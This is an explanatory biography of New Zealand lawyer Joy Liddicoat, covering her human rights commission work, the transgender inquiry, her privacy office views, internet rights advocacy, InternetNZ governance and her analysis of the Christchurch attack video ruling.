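# Joy Liddicoat: Human Rights, Internet Policy and Government Algorithms in New Zealand

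## Who is Joy Liddicoat, and what did she do as a lawyer and commissioner?

Joy Liddicoat is a New Zealand lawyer who has spent most of her career on human rights, privacy and internet policy. Her work matters to AI policy chiefly because of a 2019 report on the New Zealand government's use of algorithms. She and her colleagues at the University of Otago wrote the report and called for an independent regulator. She began working on algorithms after eight years as a Human Rights Commissioner and several more in a senior post at the country's privacy regulator.

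Most of the dates below come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's notice announcing her appointment. The start of her campaign work comes from GISWatch's author profile, *Joy Liddicoat*, and the moves from 2019 on come from Rae's newspaper profile, *Lawyer living life and embracing change*.

- About 1986 to 2002: lawyer in the public, private and community sectors
- 2002 to December 2010: Human Rights Commissioner
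- April 2011 to 2014: coordinator of an internet rights campaign at the Association for Progressive Communications (APC)
- 20 January 2015 to about 2019: Assistant Commissioner (Policy and Operations), Office of the Privacy Commissioner
- From 2019: researcher on AI and law, University of Otago
- From about 2020: lawyer at the meat company Silver Fern Farms, first on a short contract and then as senior corporate counsel

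APC is an international network of civil society groups, founded in 1990, that campaigns for open and affordable internet access. Alongside these jobs, Liddicoat was vice-president and later president of InternetNZ, the member-based non-profit responsible for .nz, New Zealand's country-code domain.

The other two organisations are independent public bodies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner oversees New Zealand's Privacy Act and investigates complaints under it. The Human Rights Commission promotes human rights and handles discrimination complaints under the Human Rights Act 1993. The Parliamentary Counsel Office's *Human Rights Act 1993*, the official text of the statute, lists among the Commission's functions promoting a better understanding of the human rights side of Te Tiriti o Waitangi. This 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown shapes the duties of New Zealand's public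 institutions generally.

### Legal practice before 2002

Liddicoat started at a Wellington law firm, where she did litigation and spent much of her time in the District Court. She soon found, Rae writes, that her interest was in why laws were the way they were, and she moved to the Justice Department. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, she practised law for 16 years before 2002 and specialised in public law.

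In an essay from the 2011 Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, Liddicoat recalled acting for victims of domestic violence when she was fresh out of law school. One client asked why she had bothered with the legal process when "my ex just ignores this and harasses me anyway" and the police were sick of coming. Liddicoat concluded that the ideals of her jurisprudence lecturers were not enough, and that law draws its moral authority from the society around it and from whether it works in practice. She was looking back some 25 years, in the middle of an argument about something else, so the essay is better evidence of what she believed in 2011 than of what she thought at the time. She had, however, applied the same test as a commissioner well before she wrote it.

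APC dates the serious start of her human rights work to 2001, when she attended the World Conference on Racism in Durban. She joined the Commission the next year. According to GayNZ.com's *Pioneering Commissioner resigns from HRC* (2010), her first responsibilities there were discrimination, harassment and violence, and women's safety in particular. She also worked on the White Ribbon campaign and on human rights in the Pacific. Her work on an inquiry into discrimination against transgender people drew the most attention.

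### The transgender inquiry

The Human Rights Commission agreed the inquiry's terms of reference in August 2006, and the resulting report, *To Be Who I Am*, is dated January 2008. The University of Otago's biography, *Joy Liddicoat*, incorrectly dates the inquiry to 2010, the year she resigned, although it lists the report under 2008. Rae repeats the 2010 date.

The idea for the transgender inquiry came from a national review of human rights, for which the Human Rights Commission consulted more than 5,000 people in 2004, according to its *Transgender inquiry summary of submissions* (2007). The review found that trans people (the inquiry's general term) were among the most marginalised groups and were unsure even whether the Human Rights Act covered them. The Commission's 2005 action plan recommended an inquiry, which Commissioner Warren Lindberg had first proposed. Liddicoat led it with Lindberg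 and the Chief Commissioner, Rosslyn Noonan, and the findings are the work of all three and a small staff. Lindberg left in February 2007, so Noonan and Liddicoat signed the foreword to the report.

The Commission held the inquiry under section 5(2)(h) of the Act, which allows it to inquire into any law, practice or procedure, governmental or not, that appears to infringe human rights. Its mandate was to make recommendations, which no one was obliged to follow. The inquiry was the first of its kind by any national human rights institution.

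Many trans people feared disclosure and disliked sensational press coverage, so the team offered several ways to take part. It held briefings in four cities in August and September 2006, then public and private hearings from October to December, including a gathering for Māori and Pacific participants. People could also write in or use an online form, and the team guaranteed confidentiality to anyone who asked. It met some 200 people, the youngest aged 11 and the oldest in her late seventies. They included trans people and their families, health professionals, academics, unions and government agencies. In 2007 the Commission published a summary of what it heard, partly so that participants could check it. The team then tested its main findings in meetings with submitters and agencies, and circulated a draft for correction.

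Four out of five submissions described discrimination. More than half raised problems at work, and more than a quarter raised harassment or safety. These figures cover only people who came forward, so they don't measure how common discrimination was among all trans New Zealanders. In a briefing on the inquiry, *Transgender Inquiry Report*, officials noted that nobody could determine the size of that population. The team could check its findings on public services against the agencies' own rules, so those findings don't depend on the population's size. The public health system barely provided gender reassignment services, and many people paid privately or went overseas.

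The rules for changing the sex on identity documents were inconsistent. To change a birth certificate, a person needed medical evidence that their body conformed to the new sex, but for a passport the Department of Internal Affairs required "full gender reassignment surgery". Officials defended the stricter rule by arguing that a border search might expose a traveller whose body did not match the passport, and that travel documents had to be trustworthy. The inquiry accepted both concerns but concluded that people are safer, and documents more reliable, when the document matches how its holder lives.

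It therefore proposed new wording for the birth certificate test. The Family Court would still need expert medical evidence, but the evidence would have to show that the applicant had taken "decisive steps" towards living permanently as the sex they wanted on the certificate. The same threshold would apply to passports and other official papers. In *Simple law change would improve transgender lives* (2008), the Human Rights Commission's press release accompanying the report, Liddicoat said the change need not weaken the integrity of state documents. The inquiry acknowledged a case for an even lower threshold, since Britain issued passports on the basis of just a letter from a doctor or psychologist.

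The Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination on the ground of sex, but its only definition is that sex "includes pregnancy and childbirth". In 2004 Georgina Beyer, the country's first transsexual Member of Parliament, proposed a bill to add gender identity. The Crown Law Office, which advises the government on law, concluded in an opinion released in August 2006 that the ground of sex already protected trans people, with or without surgery, and the bill went no further. The inquiry agreed with this reading of the Act but did not think it was safe to rely on. Foreign cases left some doubt about whether New Zealand courts would treat every form of anti-trans discrimination as sex discrimination, and few agencies knew about the Crown Law opinion. The inquiry recommended that Parliament amend the Act to state that sex includes gender identity.

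In its remaining recommendations, the inquiry asked agencies to involve trans people in decisions that affect them, and the Ministry of Health to develop treatment pathways and standards of care. It also called for separate work on intersex people, who are born with sexual or reproductive anatomy that does not fit the usual definitions of male or female. Intersex people had come to the hearings although the terms of reference did not cover them, and many objected to surgery doctors had performed on them as children. The inquiry was cautious on this subject because it had heard from no family members and no New Zealand health professionals who specialised in the field.

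Within months, the government declined to amend the Act. In *Agender 2008*, a speech to a transgender conference in May 2008, the Associate Minister of Justice, Lianne Dalziel (2008), praised the report but said the Act already provided the protection and more people needed to know about it. She listed other steps under way, including work on recording crimes against trans people and a proposal to let the Family Court make declarations of sex for citizens born overseas.

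Dalziel had a point, since people can't use a right they don't know about, and the inquiry had found that people in government didn't know about this one. But her decision left the protection resting on a legal opinion that no court had endorsed, and it still does. In November 2022 the Minister of Justice asked the Law Commission, an independent law reform body, to review the question. The Law Commission's *Ia Tangata* (2025) recommended amending the Act, as the inquiry had 17 years earlier. It proposed adding gender identity and innate variations of sex characteristics as two new grounds of discrimination, whereas the inquiry had proposed widening the meaning of sex.

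The two bodies also differed over the Act's exceptions, which permit some distinctions by sex. Liddicoat and her colleagues thought common sense and low-level dispute resolution could settle these case by case. The Law Commission saw uncertainty for landlords and employers as well as trans people, and went through 19 exceptions one at a time.

In the New Zealand Government's *Government Response to Law Commission Report on Protections in the Human Rights Act 1993*, ministers conceded that the Act has no explicit protection and that the courts have never tested the implied one. They decided that reform was "not a priority at this time". The response was out by February 2026, when the opinion blog Breaking Views discussed it in *Extremists will be irked, but Govt has put Law Commission's transgender report* (2026). Parliament has, however, changed the law on birth certificates, and went well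 beyond what the inquiry had asked for. Since June 2023, the Births, Deaths, Marriages, and Relationships Registration Act 2021 has allowed adults to change their registered sex by statutory declaration, without medical evidence or a court hearing.

### Pacific Pathways

During the inquiry, Liddicoat also studied how very small countries might protect human rights. She wrote *National Human Rights Institutions Pathways for Small Pacific States* (Liddicoat, 2007), usually called "Pacific Pathways", for the Commission and the secretariat of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's intergovernmental body. She drew on consultations in Samoa, Niue and Tuvalu. No small Pacific state then had a human rights institution accredited under the international standards.

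The people Liddicoat consulted were wary of creating new human rights commissions. In Niue the Secretary for Justice was also chief electoral officer and registrar of the court, of births, deaths and marriages, and of incorporated societies, and a new commission would have competed for the same few staff. "We need people to help us make things work," one participant told the researchers. Liddicoat argued for economies of scope instead of scale, meaning that an agency already working in, for example, health promotion would take on some human rights work too. A new body might also start inside an existing one and separate later.

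In *Human Rights Mechanisms in Small Pacific States*, Liddicoat (2009) gave the principle behind this, that rights mean something only if the mechanisms for exercising them exist in practice and work. This applied the lesson of the domestic violence client to governments. She also warned that institutions copied from elsewhere would meet resistance or fail. Progress has been slow. Nine Pacific countries met in April 2026 to discuss national human rights institutions, and the Asia Pacific Forum's *Advancing National Human Rights Institutions Across the Pacific* (2026) described them as still at different stages of building one.

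### The privacy office

Liddicoat's resignation from the Commission took effect on 24 December 2010. She went back to her legal practice, joined APC in April 2011, and returned to public office on 20 January 2015 in the new post of Assistant Privacy Commissioner. She led the office's investigations, its policy and technology work, and its data-sharing functions. In her first year the office had a technology strategy, "Making the Future", and a project on transparency reporting. Both fell within her area, though she presented them as the office's work.

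The fullest record of her thinking there is *The Right to be Forgotten*, a paper for a 2015 Law Society conference on internet law. It discusses a 2014 ruling by the European Union's highest court. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, had searched for his own name on Google and found newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of property to recover his social security debts, a matter he had long since resolved. The court let the newspaper pages stand but ordered Google to stop listing them in searches for his name. It held that a person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding such links, unless there is a particular reason to decide otherwise, such as the person's role in public life.

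Liddicoat thought that commentators had oversold the ruling, since the page stays online and other search terms still lead to it. Google has to remove a link only when the result is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". She also distinguished this right from privacy as lawyers usually understand it, because it limits access to information that is already public rather than keeping information from becoming public. She was uneasy that a company's lawyers and paralegals were making judgments that courts would once have made. Google had received more than 220,000 requests by February 2015 and had rejected about 60 per cent.

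She saw no pressing need for such a right in New Zealand and thought a separate statute unlikely, though she stressed that the office had no settled position. People could already ask an agency to correct information about them, and correction included deletion. An agency also had to take reasonable steps to ensure that information was accurate, up to date, relevant and not misleading before using it. (The privacy office had cited the same rule to the transgender inquiry when discussing incorrect gender records.) An employer or insurer who relied unfairly on outdated search results might therefore break the law whatever Google did. She also pointed to remedies in harassment, copyright and broadcasting law, and to a 1986 High Court case which suggested that privacy can "grow back" over facts that were once public.

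This long list does not quite cover the Spanish case. The notices about González were accurate, so a right to correct errors would have done little for him. The duty to keep information relevant and up to date comes closer, but Liddicoat left open whether it applies to search results. In *The Right to Be Forgotten in New Zealand Business*, Opland later traced this gap to international guidelines of 1980 that allowed erasure only after a successful challenge to accuracy. He also described a company that regulators in New Zealand and Canada had both investigated, with starkly different outcomes. A later Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, has also moved away from the 2015 view. According to IAPP's *NZ privacy commissioner seeks review of the Privacy Act*, he wants to introduce a right to be forgotten because he is worried about children's digital footprints.

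The University of Otago lists two more pieces that Liddicoat wrote in these years. "The Dark Side of the Internet" is a 2016 paper for the same Law Society conference, and "Dignity online and offline" is the lead chapter of a 2017 book on human dignity. She held the privacy post until she moved to Otago. Rae dates that move to 2019, so Liddicoat left the office that year or shortly before.

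## Why did she argue that human rights belong in internet governance?

Liddicoat thought that the rights people already have under international law apply online, so anyone who makes rules for the internet has to respect them. Governments accepted this legal point in 2012, at least on paper. She also thought that the engineers who built the internet had worked from values close to those of human rights law, and that they would make good allies against governments that interfered with the internet. Her claim about the engineers is more unusual and easier to dispute.

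### The APC campaign

Liddicoat coordinated the campaign "Internet Rights are Human Rights", which began in November 2010, a few months before she joined. APC wanted to secure freedom of expression and association online by strengthening the people who defend human rights. It cited Pakistan, where the government blocked YouTube in February 2010 after someone posted a video of the president losing his temper, then blocked all of Facebook in May over a "blasphemous" campaign. APC documented cases like these, lobbied at the IGF and the UN, and trained women's rights activists to communicate securely.

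In June 2011 APC and the Swedish foreign ministry held an event in Geneva during a session of the UN Human Rights Council, the forum where governments set human rights standards. Frank La Rue, the UN's Special Rapporteur (independent expert) on freedom of expression, presented a report on the internet. According to APC, the panel included Egyptian blogger Manal Hassan and Shahzad Ahmad of the Pakistani group Bytes for All, and Liddicoat gave the closing remarks. More than 40 countries signed a statement commending the report.

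Liddicoat told APC in an interview that the UN had not declared internet access a human right, although many news outlets had reported that it had. She thought the important question was whether people needed new rights for the internet or already had the ones they needed, and she saw no general agreement among governments on that. A year later the Human Rights Council resolved that people's offline rights, particularly freedom of expression, also need protection online, and no country opposed the resolution. It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to this.

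The campaign also had to persuade human rights organisations. When APC surveyed mainstream ones in 2012, they saw major conceptual differences between their approach and that of internet activists. APC's *Internet rights are human rights* (2013), a set of training modules meant to help both groups, has an introductory unit and others on expression, association and privacy. APC credits David Souter with the first three and Carly Nyst with the one on privacy. Bytes for All ran a two-day workshop in Rawalpindi, where case studies led participants to discuss how religious and cultural values limit free expression.

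### The exchange with Vint Cerf

La Rue's report also drew a reply from Vint Cerf, a co-designer of the internet's core protocols and a Google vice-president. In a *New York Times* article titled "Internet Access Is Not a Human Right", Cerf (2012) argued that technology enables rights but is never a right itself. In his view, a human right must be something people need for a healthy, meaningful life, such as freedom from torture. People once needed a horse to make a living, he wrote, but the right worth protecting was the right to make a living. He warned that if we treat a technology as a human right, we will end up valuing the wrong things.

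Cerf thought there was a better case for calling access a civil right, meaning one that the law confers. The United States already had a policy of "universal service", under which even remote areas must have telephones. But he thought engineers' duty to support people's rights and keep users safe was more important.

Liddicoat (2012) replied to Cerf on behalf of APC in an open letter on 13 January. She agreed that access is an enabler of rights and said La Rue did too. She complained that Cerf had seemed to imply that La Rue disagreed, which was a little unfair, since Cerf had written that the UN report treated the internet as a means to an end. She also corrected him on the law, noting that civil rights are a subset of human rights.

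Her more substantial point was that access includes content, and Cerf had discussed only infrastructure. Congress was then considering two anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, which she saw as threats to the internet's openness. She also reported that many people had qualified Cerf's view, arguing that cutting someone off from the internet becomes a human rights issue as governments and companies increasingly require people to go online to enrol in school, file taxes or use a bank.

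This qualification matters more than the label. Cerf's horse example is a good argument against writing a particular technology into a list of rights. It doesn't justify a government cutting people off from the only way to enrol in school, and nothing in his article suggests that he thought it did. Some readers rejected even his narrower conclusion. One such reply appeared in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

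Liddicoat was happiest with Cerf's appeal to engineers. She thanked him and his colleagues for having "hard-baked human rights into internet protocols".

### The argument from RFC 1591

She had first made this claim the previous September, at the IGF in Nairobi. On the eve of the forum, APC brought together almost a hundred people to discuss access and rights. In *Connect your Rights! Internet Rights are Human Rights*, Liddicoat (2011) called the similarity of their concerns "startling" because they came from so many parts of the global south. More than thirty of the forum's 92 workshops and open forums dealt with rights, according to APC's *Priorities for the Seventh Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* (2012). But in a session on governance principles, Liddicoat heard nobody discuss how human rights form part of the internet's architecture.

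Her own interest in that question came from her work with .nz. As a newcomer to the domain name system, which matches names to network addresses, she took what she called a "naïve and legalistic approach" and read its founding documents. These belong to a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), in which internet engineers publish standards, procedures and background information. Many come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that develops technical standards for the internet.

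Liddicoat began with how engineers adopt RFCs. They wait for "rough consensus", which she saw as a kind of principled pragmatism. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the chair of a working group may declare rough consensus once the group has truly considered and answered an objection, even if the objector still disagrees. A hundred people in favour and five against may not be rough consensus if nobody has addressed the five's objections.

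She then turned to the wording of RFC 1591, which sets out who should run top-level domains such as .com and .nz. *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation* (Postel, 1994) describes the administrators of country domains as performing "a public service on behalf of the Internet community". Each manager is a trustee for both the nation and internet users worldwide, and must be able to do an "equitable, just, honest, and competent job". Postel considered it appropriate to worry about responsibilities and service, rather than "rights" and "ownership" of domains.

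Liddicoat thought a domain manager's role resembled a government's role under human rights law. Under that law, people hold rights, and governments must protect those rights and may not use their power for their own ends. Similarly, a domain manager holds a domain for the people it serves. She concluded that the internet's engineers had "baked" human rights into its design.

Participants in Nairobi were complaining that governments interfered with the internet in the name of protecting citizens. Liddicoat's argument was meant to give engineers their own reasons to object, because it implied that those governments were violating the principles of the domain name system as well as human rights. She called for a new initiative to bring engineers and human rights advocates together.

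Her letter to Cerf repeated APC's proposal to make human rights the main theme of the 2012 IGF. According to APC's summary of a magazine essay she wrote that November, she argued that free expression can fully support democratic change only when people can exercise their other rights too. The IGF still listed her as a speaker in 2014, as a human rights specialist for APC.

### The paper with Avri Doria

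The comparison became a longer study after Liddicoat talked with Avri Doria, a specialist in internet protocols, on a bus in Nairobi. They published *Human Rights and Internet Protocols* in December 2012. The Internet Society (2012), a non-profit with close ties to the engineers, commissioned it jointly with APC, and two of the society's staff contributed. The society therefore had some interest in a favourable comparison, though Liddicoat and Doria reported many differences.

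They compared how the IETF makes protocols with how the UN makes human rights standards:

| | Internet protocols | Human rights standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone, as an individual | Governments; accredited groups can attend and sometimes comment |
| How a standard passes | Rough consensus, with no formal vote | Usually consensus among governments |
| Who follows it | Whoever chooses to adopt it | States that choose to sign up |
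| Revision | Expected as technology changes | Rare, partly because campaigners fear a weaker text |
| Oversight | No dedicated monitoring body | Expert committees that review each country |

Non-discrimination is their clearest example of a shared principle. Postel required domain managers to apply the same rules to every request and to treat academic, commercial and other users equally. Article 1 of the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights.

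Other parallels are looser. Under the "robustness principle", software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. Liddicoat and Doria compared this to exercising one's own rights with restraint while tolerating other people's, which is closer to a metaphor than a shared rule. They associated the "end-to-end" principle with users' freedom to create at the edges of the network, but could not agree on whether it had a true counterpart in human rights.

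The paper is more careful than the Nairobi post. Liddicoat and Doria noted that "rights" in RFC 1591 refers to the ownership of domain names, not to human rights. They also rejected the comparison between domain managers and governments that Liddicoat had made a year earlier. They still concluded that human rights principles are part of the internet's "DNA".

The difference that worried them most was the role of governments. Human rights law depends on governments to enforce it. The IETF works on the multistakeholder model, in which governments, business, engineers and civil society make policy together and governments have no special status. (Liddicoat later doubted parts of this model.) An engineer who resists government involvement may be defending free speech, but a campaigner who needs governments to act can easily see the resistance as obstruction. The two authors hoped each side would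 learn the other's reasons, and suggested that human rights advocates might offer engineers assessments of how particular policies affect people's rights.

### Do the documents protect anyone?

RFC 1591 is weaker evidence than Liddicoat suggested. Its opening note says that it does not specify any internet standard. It concerns the administration of names, and even a perfectly fair manager of Pakistan's country domain could not have kept YouTube available there in 2010.

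The rule on equal treatment is also narrow, because Postel meant it to stop managers from favouring the customers of a related business, such as a particular network provider. The body that oversaw domain names would normally step in only if a manager had "substantially mis-behaved", and he set out no remedy for an ordinary user whom a manager treated unfairly. Liddicoat judged law by whether it works in practice, and trusteeship without a remedy does poorly on that test.

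The IETF has no membership and lets anyone take part, whereas the UN excludes groups without accreditation. But writing IETF documents requires time and technical skill, so the people who do it may not resemble the people who use the internet. Most of those who wrote the original protocols worked at universities on US government funding. Resnick also admitted that IETF decisions increasingly looked like votes, with the majority often winning before anyone had considered the minority's concerns.

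Scholars have since criticised this way of thinking. Mueller and Badiei (2019), in *Requiem for a Dream*, used two cases where standards work involved rights issues to argue that human rights are mainly a political and institutional achievement that technical design cannot simply deliver. Badiei and Fidler, in *The Would-Be Technocracy*, objected to "design determinism" and wanted researchers to judge a protocol's effects in the setting where people use it.

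These objections refute the claim that engineers secured human rights by design. They are much weaker against Liddicoat's more modest claim that engineers and human rights advocates share some values and should talk to each other. She had ended the Nairobi post by saying that human rights have only the meaning and authority "we give them in practice", which is close to Mueller and Badiei's view.

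Later work inside the technical community has mostly treated rights as something to check for. *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017) proposed guidelines modelled on existing ones for privacy, and *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024) updated them. Both are themselves RFCs, though informational ones. Checking new protocols seems more useful than searching old documents for reassurance, since a designer can ask how a protocol will affect people before anyone adopts it.

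### Surveillance in New Zealand

Liddicoat's last major piece from the campaign years, GISWatch's *Eyes on New Zealand* (2014), shows how much human rights online depend on national law. She wrote it for APC and Tech Liberty, a volunteer digital rights group. It begins in 2012, when New Zealand police helped the FBI raid the home of Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-sharing service Megaupload, over alleged copyright infringement. The case revealed that the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) had been spying on him. The GCSB is New Zealand's arm of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Dotcom was a permanent resident, and the agency had repeatedly assured the public that it did not spy on residents or citizens.

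An official investigation by Rebecca Kitteridge found that he was one of many, and that the agency had spied on 88 New Zealanders over the years. For instance, the GCSB had believed that the ban did not cover metadata (the record of who contacted whom and when) because metadata was not a "communication". Kitteridge thought the agency had misread the law but did not blame it, because the law was unclear.

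Parliament responded in 2013 by changing the law in the agency's favour. One act retrospectively validated the spying and allowed surveillance of New Zealanders. Another let the GCSB approve or refuse significant changes to the country's telecommunications networks. Thousands of people had rallied against the bills. The Human Rights Commission, Liddicoat's former employer, had also sent the prime minister a report on its concerns. In a July 2013 article for APC, Liddicoat wrote that the Commission's funding was under threat as a result.

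The second statute is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the internet's design protects people. New Zealand's networks ran on the same protocols before and after 2013, but those protocols didn't stop Parliament from giving a spy agency a say in how companies built the networks. Liddicoat didn't draw this conclusion in the report, but her recommendations were all political and legal. She wanted more support for the few local groups working on these issues, regular monitoring of internet freedom, and a review of both Acts in light of a July 2014 UN report that found that collecting metadata violates the right to privacy.

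## What did she do at InternetNZ, and what did she conclude from the Christchurch attack?

Liddicoat helped govern .nz for most of the years from 2007 to 2024, first at a subsidiary of InternetNZ and then on InternetNZ's Council. Twice in that time she had to consider what internet organisations should do about violent content. The first was in March 2019, when a terrorist broadcast a massacre in Christchurch on Facebook. The second was in 2021, when two Māori councillors resigned over racism at InternetNZ after it failed to act on a video that threatened Māori. Both times she accepted more intervention than internet organisations had traditionally wanted.

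### Her offices

She joined the .nz Oversight Committee in October 2007, according to InternetNZ's *2024 Council election announcements* (2024), and helped it become the Domain Name Commission, the InternetNZ company that enforces the rules for .nz names. InternetNZ's notice lists her as chair of the Commission from 2012 to 2013, while other biographies give 2010 to 2014.

Domain Name Commission (2011) minutes name her as chair on 15 December 2011, so a 2012 start date is too late. She was still chair in March 2013, according to Domain Name Commission (2013) minutes. She may have started in 2010, because the Domain Name Commission (2010) minutes for that December list her first, but they don't identify a chair. David Farrar had taken over by August 2014, according to Scoop's *InternetNZ appoints Adam Hunt to DNCL Board; reappoints Kenneth Johnston*.

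Liddicoat won the vice-presidency in a by-election that InternetNZ announced on 22 August 2014, as Scoop's *Joy Liddicoat elected Vice President* (2014) records. InternetNZ's notice is also wrong on this point, dating her vice-presidency from 2013. Members re-elected her in 2015 and again in 2018, when she stood unopposed. Her candidate statement in InternetNZ's *2018 Council elections* (2018) lists her work on privacy protections for WHOIS, the public lookup of who holds a domain name. She had also pushed for a reorganisation in 2017, which brought the separate company that ran the .nz registry into InternetNZ.

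### The presidency and the two resignations

Three people stood for President of InternetNZ in July 2021. Hīria Te Rangi, a councillor, ran jointly with Jay Daley, a former head of the .nz registry who was standing for Vice President. They called for a "major reset", with a more diverse membership and a focus on the internet's real harms instead of "1990's principles". Liddicoat offered experience and a "calm, measured approach", according to the candidates' statements in *2021 Council elections* (2021). The members elected Liddicoat as President and Daley as Vice President. In *Thoughts from our new President* (2021), Liddicoat noted that she was the first woman in the post and the first "out and proud" member of the rainbow community.

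Amber Craig, a councillor since 2013, had resigned in June, and Te Rangi resigned after losing the election. Craig told members she could not accept "the lack of a consensus acknowledgement of systemic racism" on the Council. In an interview with BusinessDesk (2021), Te Rangi admitted that her departure might look like sour grapes, but she refused to lend her mana (standing) to a box-ticking consultation on policies she believed would harm Māori.

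Both were also angry about a YouTube video that threatened mass violence against Māori. It appeared in May or June 2021 (accounts differ) and stayed up for nearly 24 hours. Te Rangi said she had emailed the Council for help and met "complete silence", and that Māori technologists and advocates eventually got the video removed. She accepted that InternetNZ could not filter the internet, but she wanted it to condemn such material publicly and use its contacts at Google and YouTube.

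Liddicoat told BusinessDesk that the two had set "a very strong challenge" that she was ready to meet. She said part of the problem was structural, because New Zealand's incorporated societies rest on "very old British colonial laws" and strict constitutions that don't reflect how Māori work.

This explanation is partly right. Members elected most of the Council, and Te Rangi described the 430 or so members as mostly Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) working in technology. The terms of reference reproduced in InternetNZ's *Independent Review* acknowledge that the voting system kept Māori off the Council for many years and that nobody tried to fix this by other means. But the explanation doesn't account for councillors' failure to answer an email about a death threat, since no colonial law prevented them from replying.

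On 13 August the Council conceded Craig's main point. In *Council report back*, Liddicoat and Daley (2021) wrote on its behalf that it "acknowledges the reality of systemic racism" in the country and in InternetNZ. They announced an independent review and condemned "dangerous speech", meaning expression that makes its audience more likely to condone or join in violence against a group. InternetNZ was not ready to police such speech, but it would press for an independent review of the agencies responsible for doing so.

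They also wrote that the founding vision of an "open and uncapturable" internet was no longer "a sufficient framework". In 2011 Liddicoat had looked to the internet's founding documents for support on human rights. She signed the statement, but it was the Council's, so it doesn't prove that she had changed her mind.

The Council had already created a Māori Design Group in May 2021, which Craig, Te Rangi and a third councillor, Sarah Lee, had proposed. Its six advisers were to help InternetNZ work out how to honour Te Tiriti. Liddicoat defended the group, saying the Council should not expect its Māori members to lead and do so much of this work themselves.

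Hana O'Regan, chief executive of CORE Education, led the review. In November 2022, NZ Herald reported that the review had found systemic racism and that InternetNZ had reacted too slowly to the video. InternetNZ now admits in *Systemic racism review* that it failed to defend Māori communities and that "we were wrong".

When chief executive Jordan Carter left InternetNZ after about a decade, the Council chose Vivien Maidaborn to replace him. She had led three community organisations and was working for UNICEF in Vietnam. In the announcement carried by Scoop, Liddicoat cited Maidaborn's leadership experience and her ability to get policy results with government. Liddicoat also said the appointment mattered partly because InternetNZ had committed to becoming "Te Tiriti o Waitangi centric". Maidaborn started on 17 October 2022, and Liddicoat's term ended on 25 July 2024.

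### Did the commitments last?

InternetNZ's commitment to Te Tiriti has survived a serious attempt to remove it. A 2022 law required incorporated societies to adopt new constitutions, and InternetNZ used the rewrite to put Te Tiriti at the centre of its work. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, argued that the draft would lead to censorship of .nz sites and urged supporters to join and vote. Membership rose from 280 to 2,110 in February 2025, according to NZ Herald's *InternetNZ sees an explosion in membership*.

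However, only people who had been members for three months could vote. On 31 March, members adopted the constitution by 156 votes to 27, according to the minutes from InternetNZ (2025). The 156 votes were 85 per cent of those cast for or against, but came from only 43 per cent of the 363 eligible members.

The newcomers were able to vote at the annual general meeting in July. Farrar, who had served with Liddicoat on the Domain Name Commission's board, moved to delete the commitment to "centring Te Tiriti o Waitangi". David Harvey, a former judge and Free Speech Union member, seconded the motion. InternetNZ's *Minutes of the 2025 Annual General Meeting* (2025) record that it failed, with 355 votes for and 695 against. Members also kept a rule that at least two Board members must have expertise in Te Tiriti, the Māori world or Māori governance. The campaign had also drawn opponents to InternetNZ,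 as some new members said in a survey that they had joined to counter "right-wing groups".

The Free Speech Union did better in elections to the nine-member Board, which replaced the Council. Members elected the union's chief executive, Jonathan Ayling, in 2025 and Douglas Brown, a lawyer from the union's council, in 2026. Members have not reopened the constitutional question, and InternetNZ's *Members decide motions at AGM 2026* (2026) lists nine motions, none about Te Tiriti.

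It is harder to tell how much the commitment has changed. InternetNZ distributed just under $1 million in 2024/25 through a programme that includes support for Māori communities and organisations. In 2021, Liddicoat and Daley complained that InternetNZ had never set out a vision of what honouring Te Tiriti meant. Four years later its chair, Stephen Judd, was still promising a "clearer vision" and practical steps. "Enlivening Te Tiriti" was on the Board's confidential agenda in June 2026.

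### The Christchurch video

Liddicoat had already written about violent content in mid-2019, when she was Vice President of InternetNZ and worked on an AI and law project at the University of Otago. She was the sole author of *Algorithms and social media*, a country report for APC's GISWatch collection on AI and human rights. The report discusses InternetNZ's own response and quotes its chief executive at length, so she was not a detached observer.

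On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques and streamed the attack on Facebook. Facebook removed the stream within 27 minutes of its upload, after about 4,000 people had viewed it. By then others had copied it to 4chan, 8chan and elsewhere. Within 24 hours platforms had removed 1.5 million copies, and users were uploading about one copy a second to YouTube. Liddicoat, like many others, came across the video by accident while following the news on Twitter.

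Three days after the attack, the chief censor, David Shanks, ruled that the video was "objectionable" under the Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993, which made it a crime to possess or distribute it. He distinguished it from offensive but legal hate speech because he thought its maker had designed it to inspire more murders. Reporters, researchers and academics could apply for an exemption. Shanks later ruled the attacker's manifesto objectionable too, and a review board upheld his decision.

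Liddicoat concluded that prompt classification had allowed people to take the video down "according to the rule of law". A public official had applied a test that Parliament had written, considered whether the limit on free expression was justified under the Bill of Rights Act, and faced review. In 2015 she had worried about Google's staff making judgments that once belonged to courts, but in this case the state still decided what was illegal.

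The Free Speech Coalition, the forerunner of the Free Speech Union, condemned the attack but objected to the ban on the manifesto. It argued that New Zealanders "need to be able to understand the nature of evil". Liddicoat noted that it had not objected to the ruling on the video. Her reasoning is stronger for the video, because the exemptions protected reporting and research. She acknowledged in a footnote that the censor had made no similar tailored arrangement for the manifesto, and she didn't explain why the public should not be allowed to read it.

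### Can a later ruling justify earlier blocking?

Some internet providers had blocked sites carrying the video on the day of the attack, before any ruling. Critics, including the Free Speech Coalition, complained that no law authorised this. Liddicoat agreed that the providers had taken a risk. But the ruling was retroactive, so the video counted as objectionable from its creation, and she concluded that the providers had not acted unlawfully. She added that the criticisms "might have been more valid" if Shanks had decided the other way.

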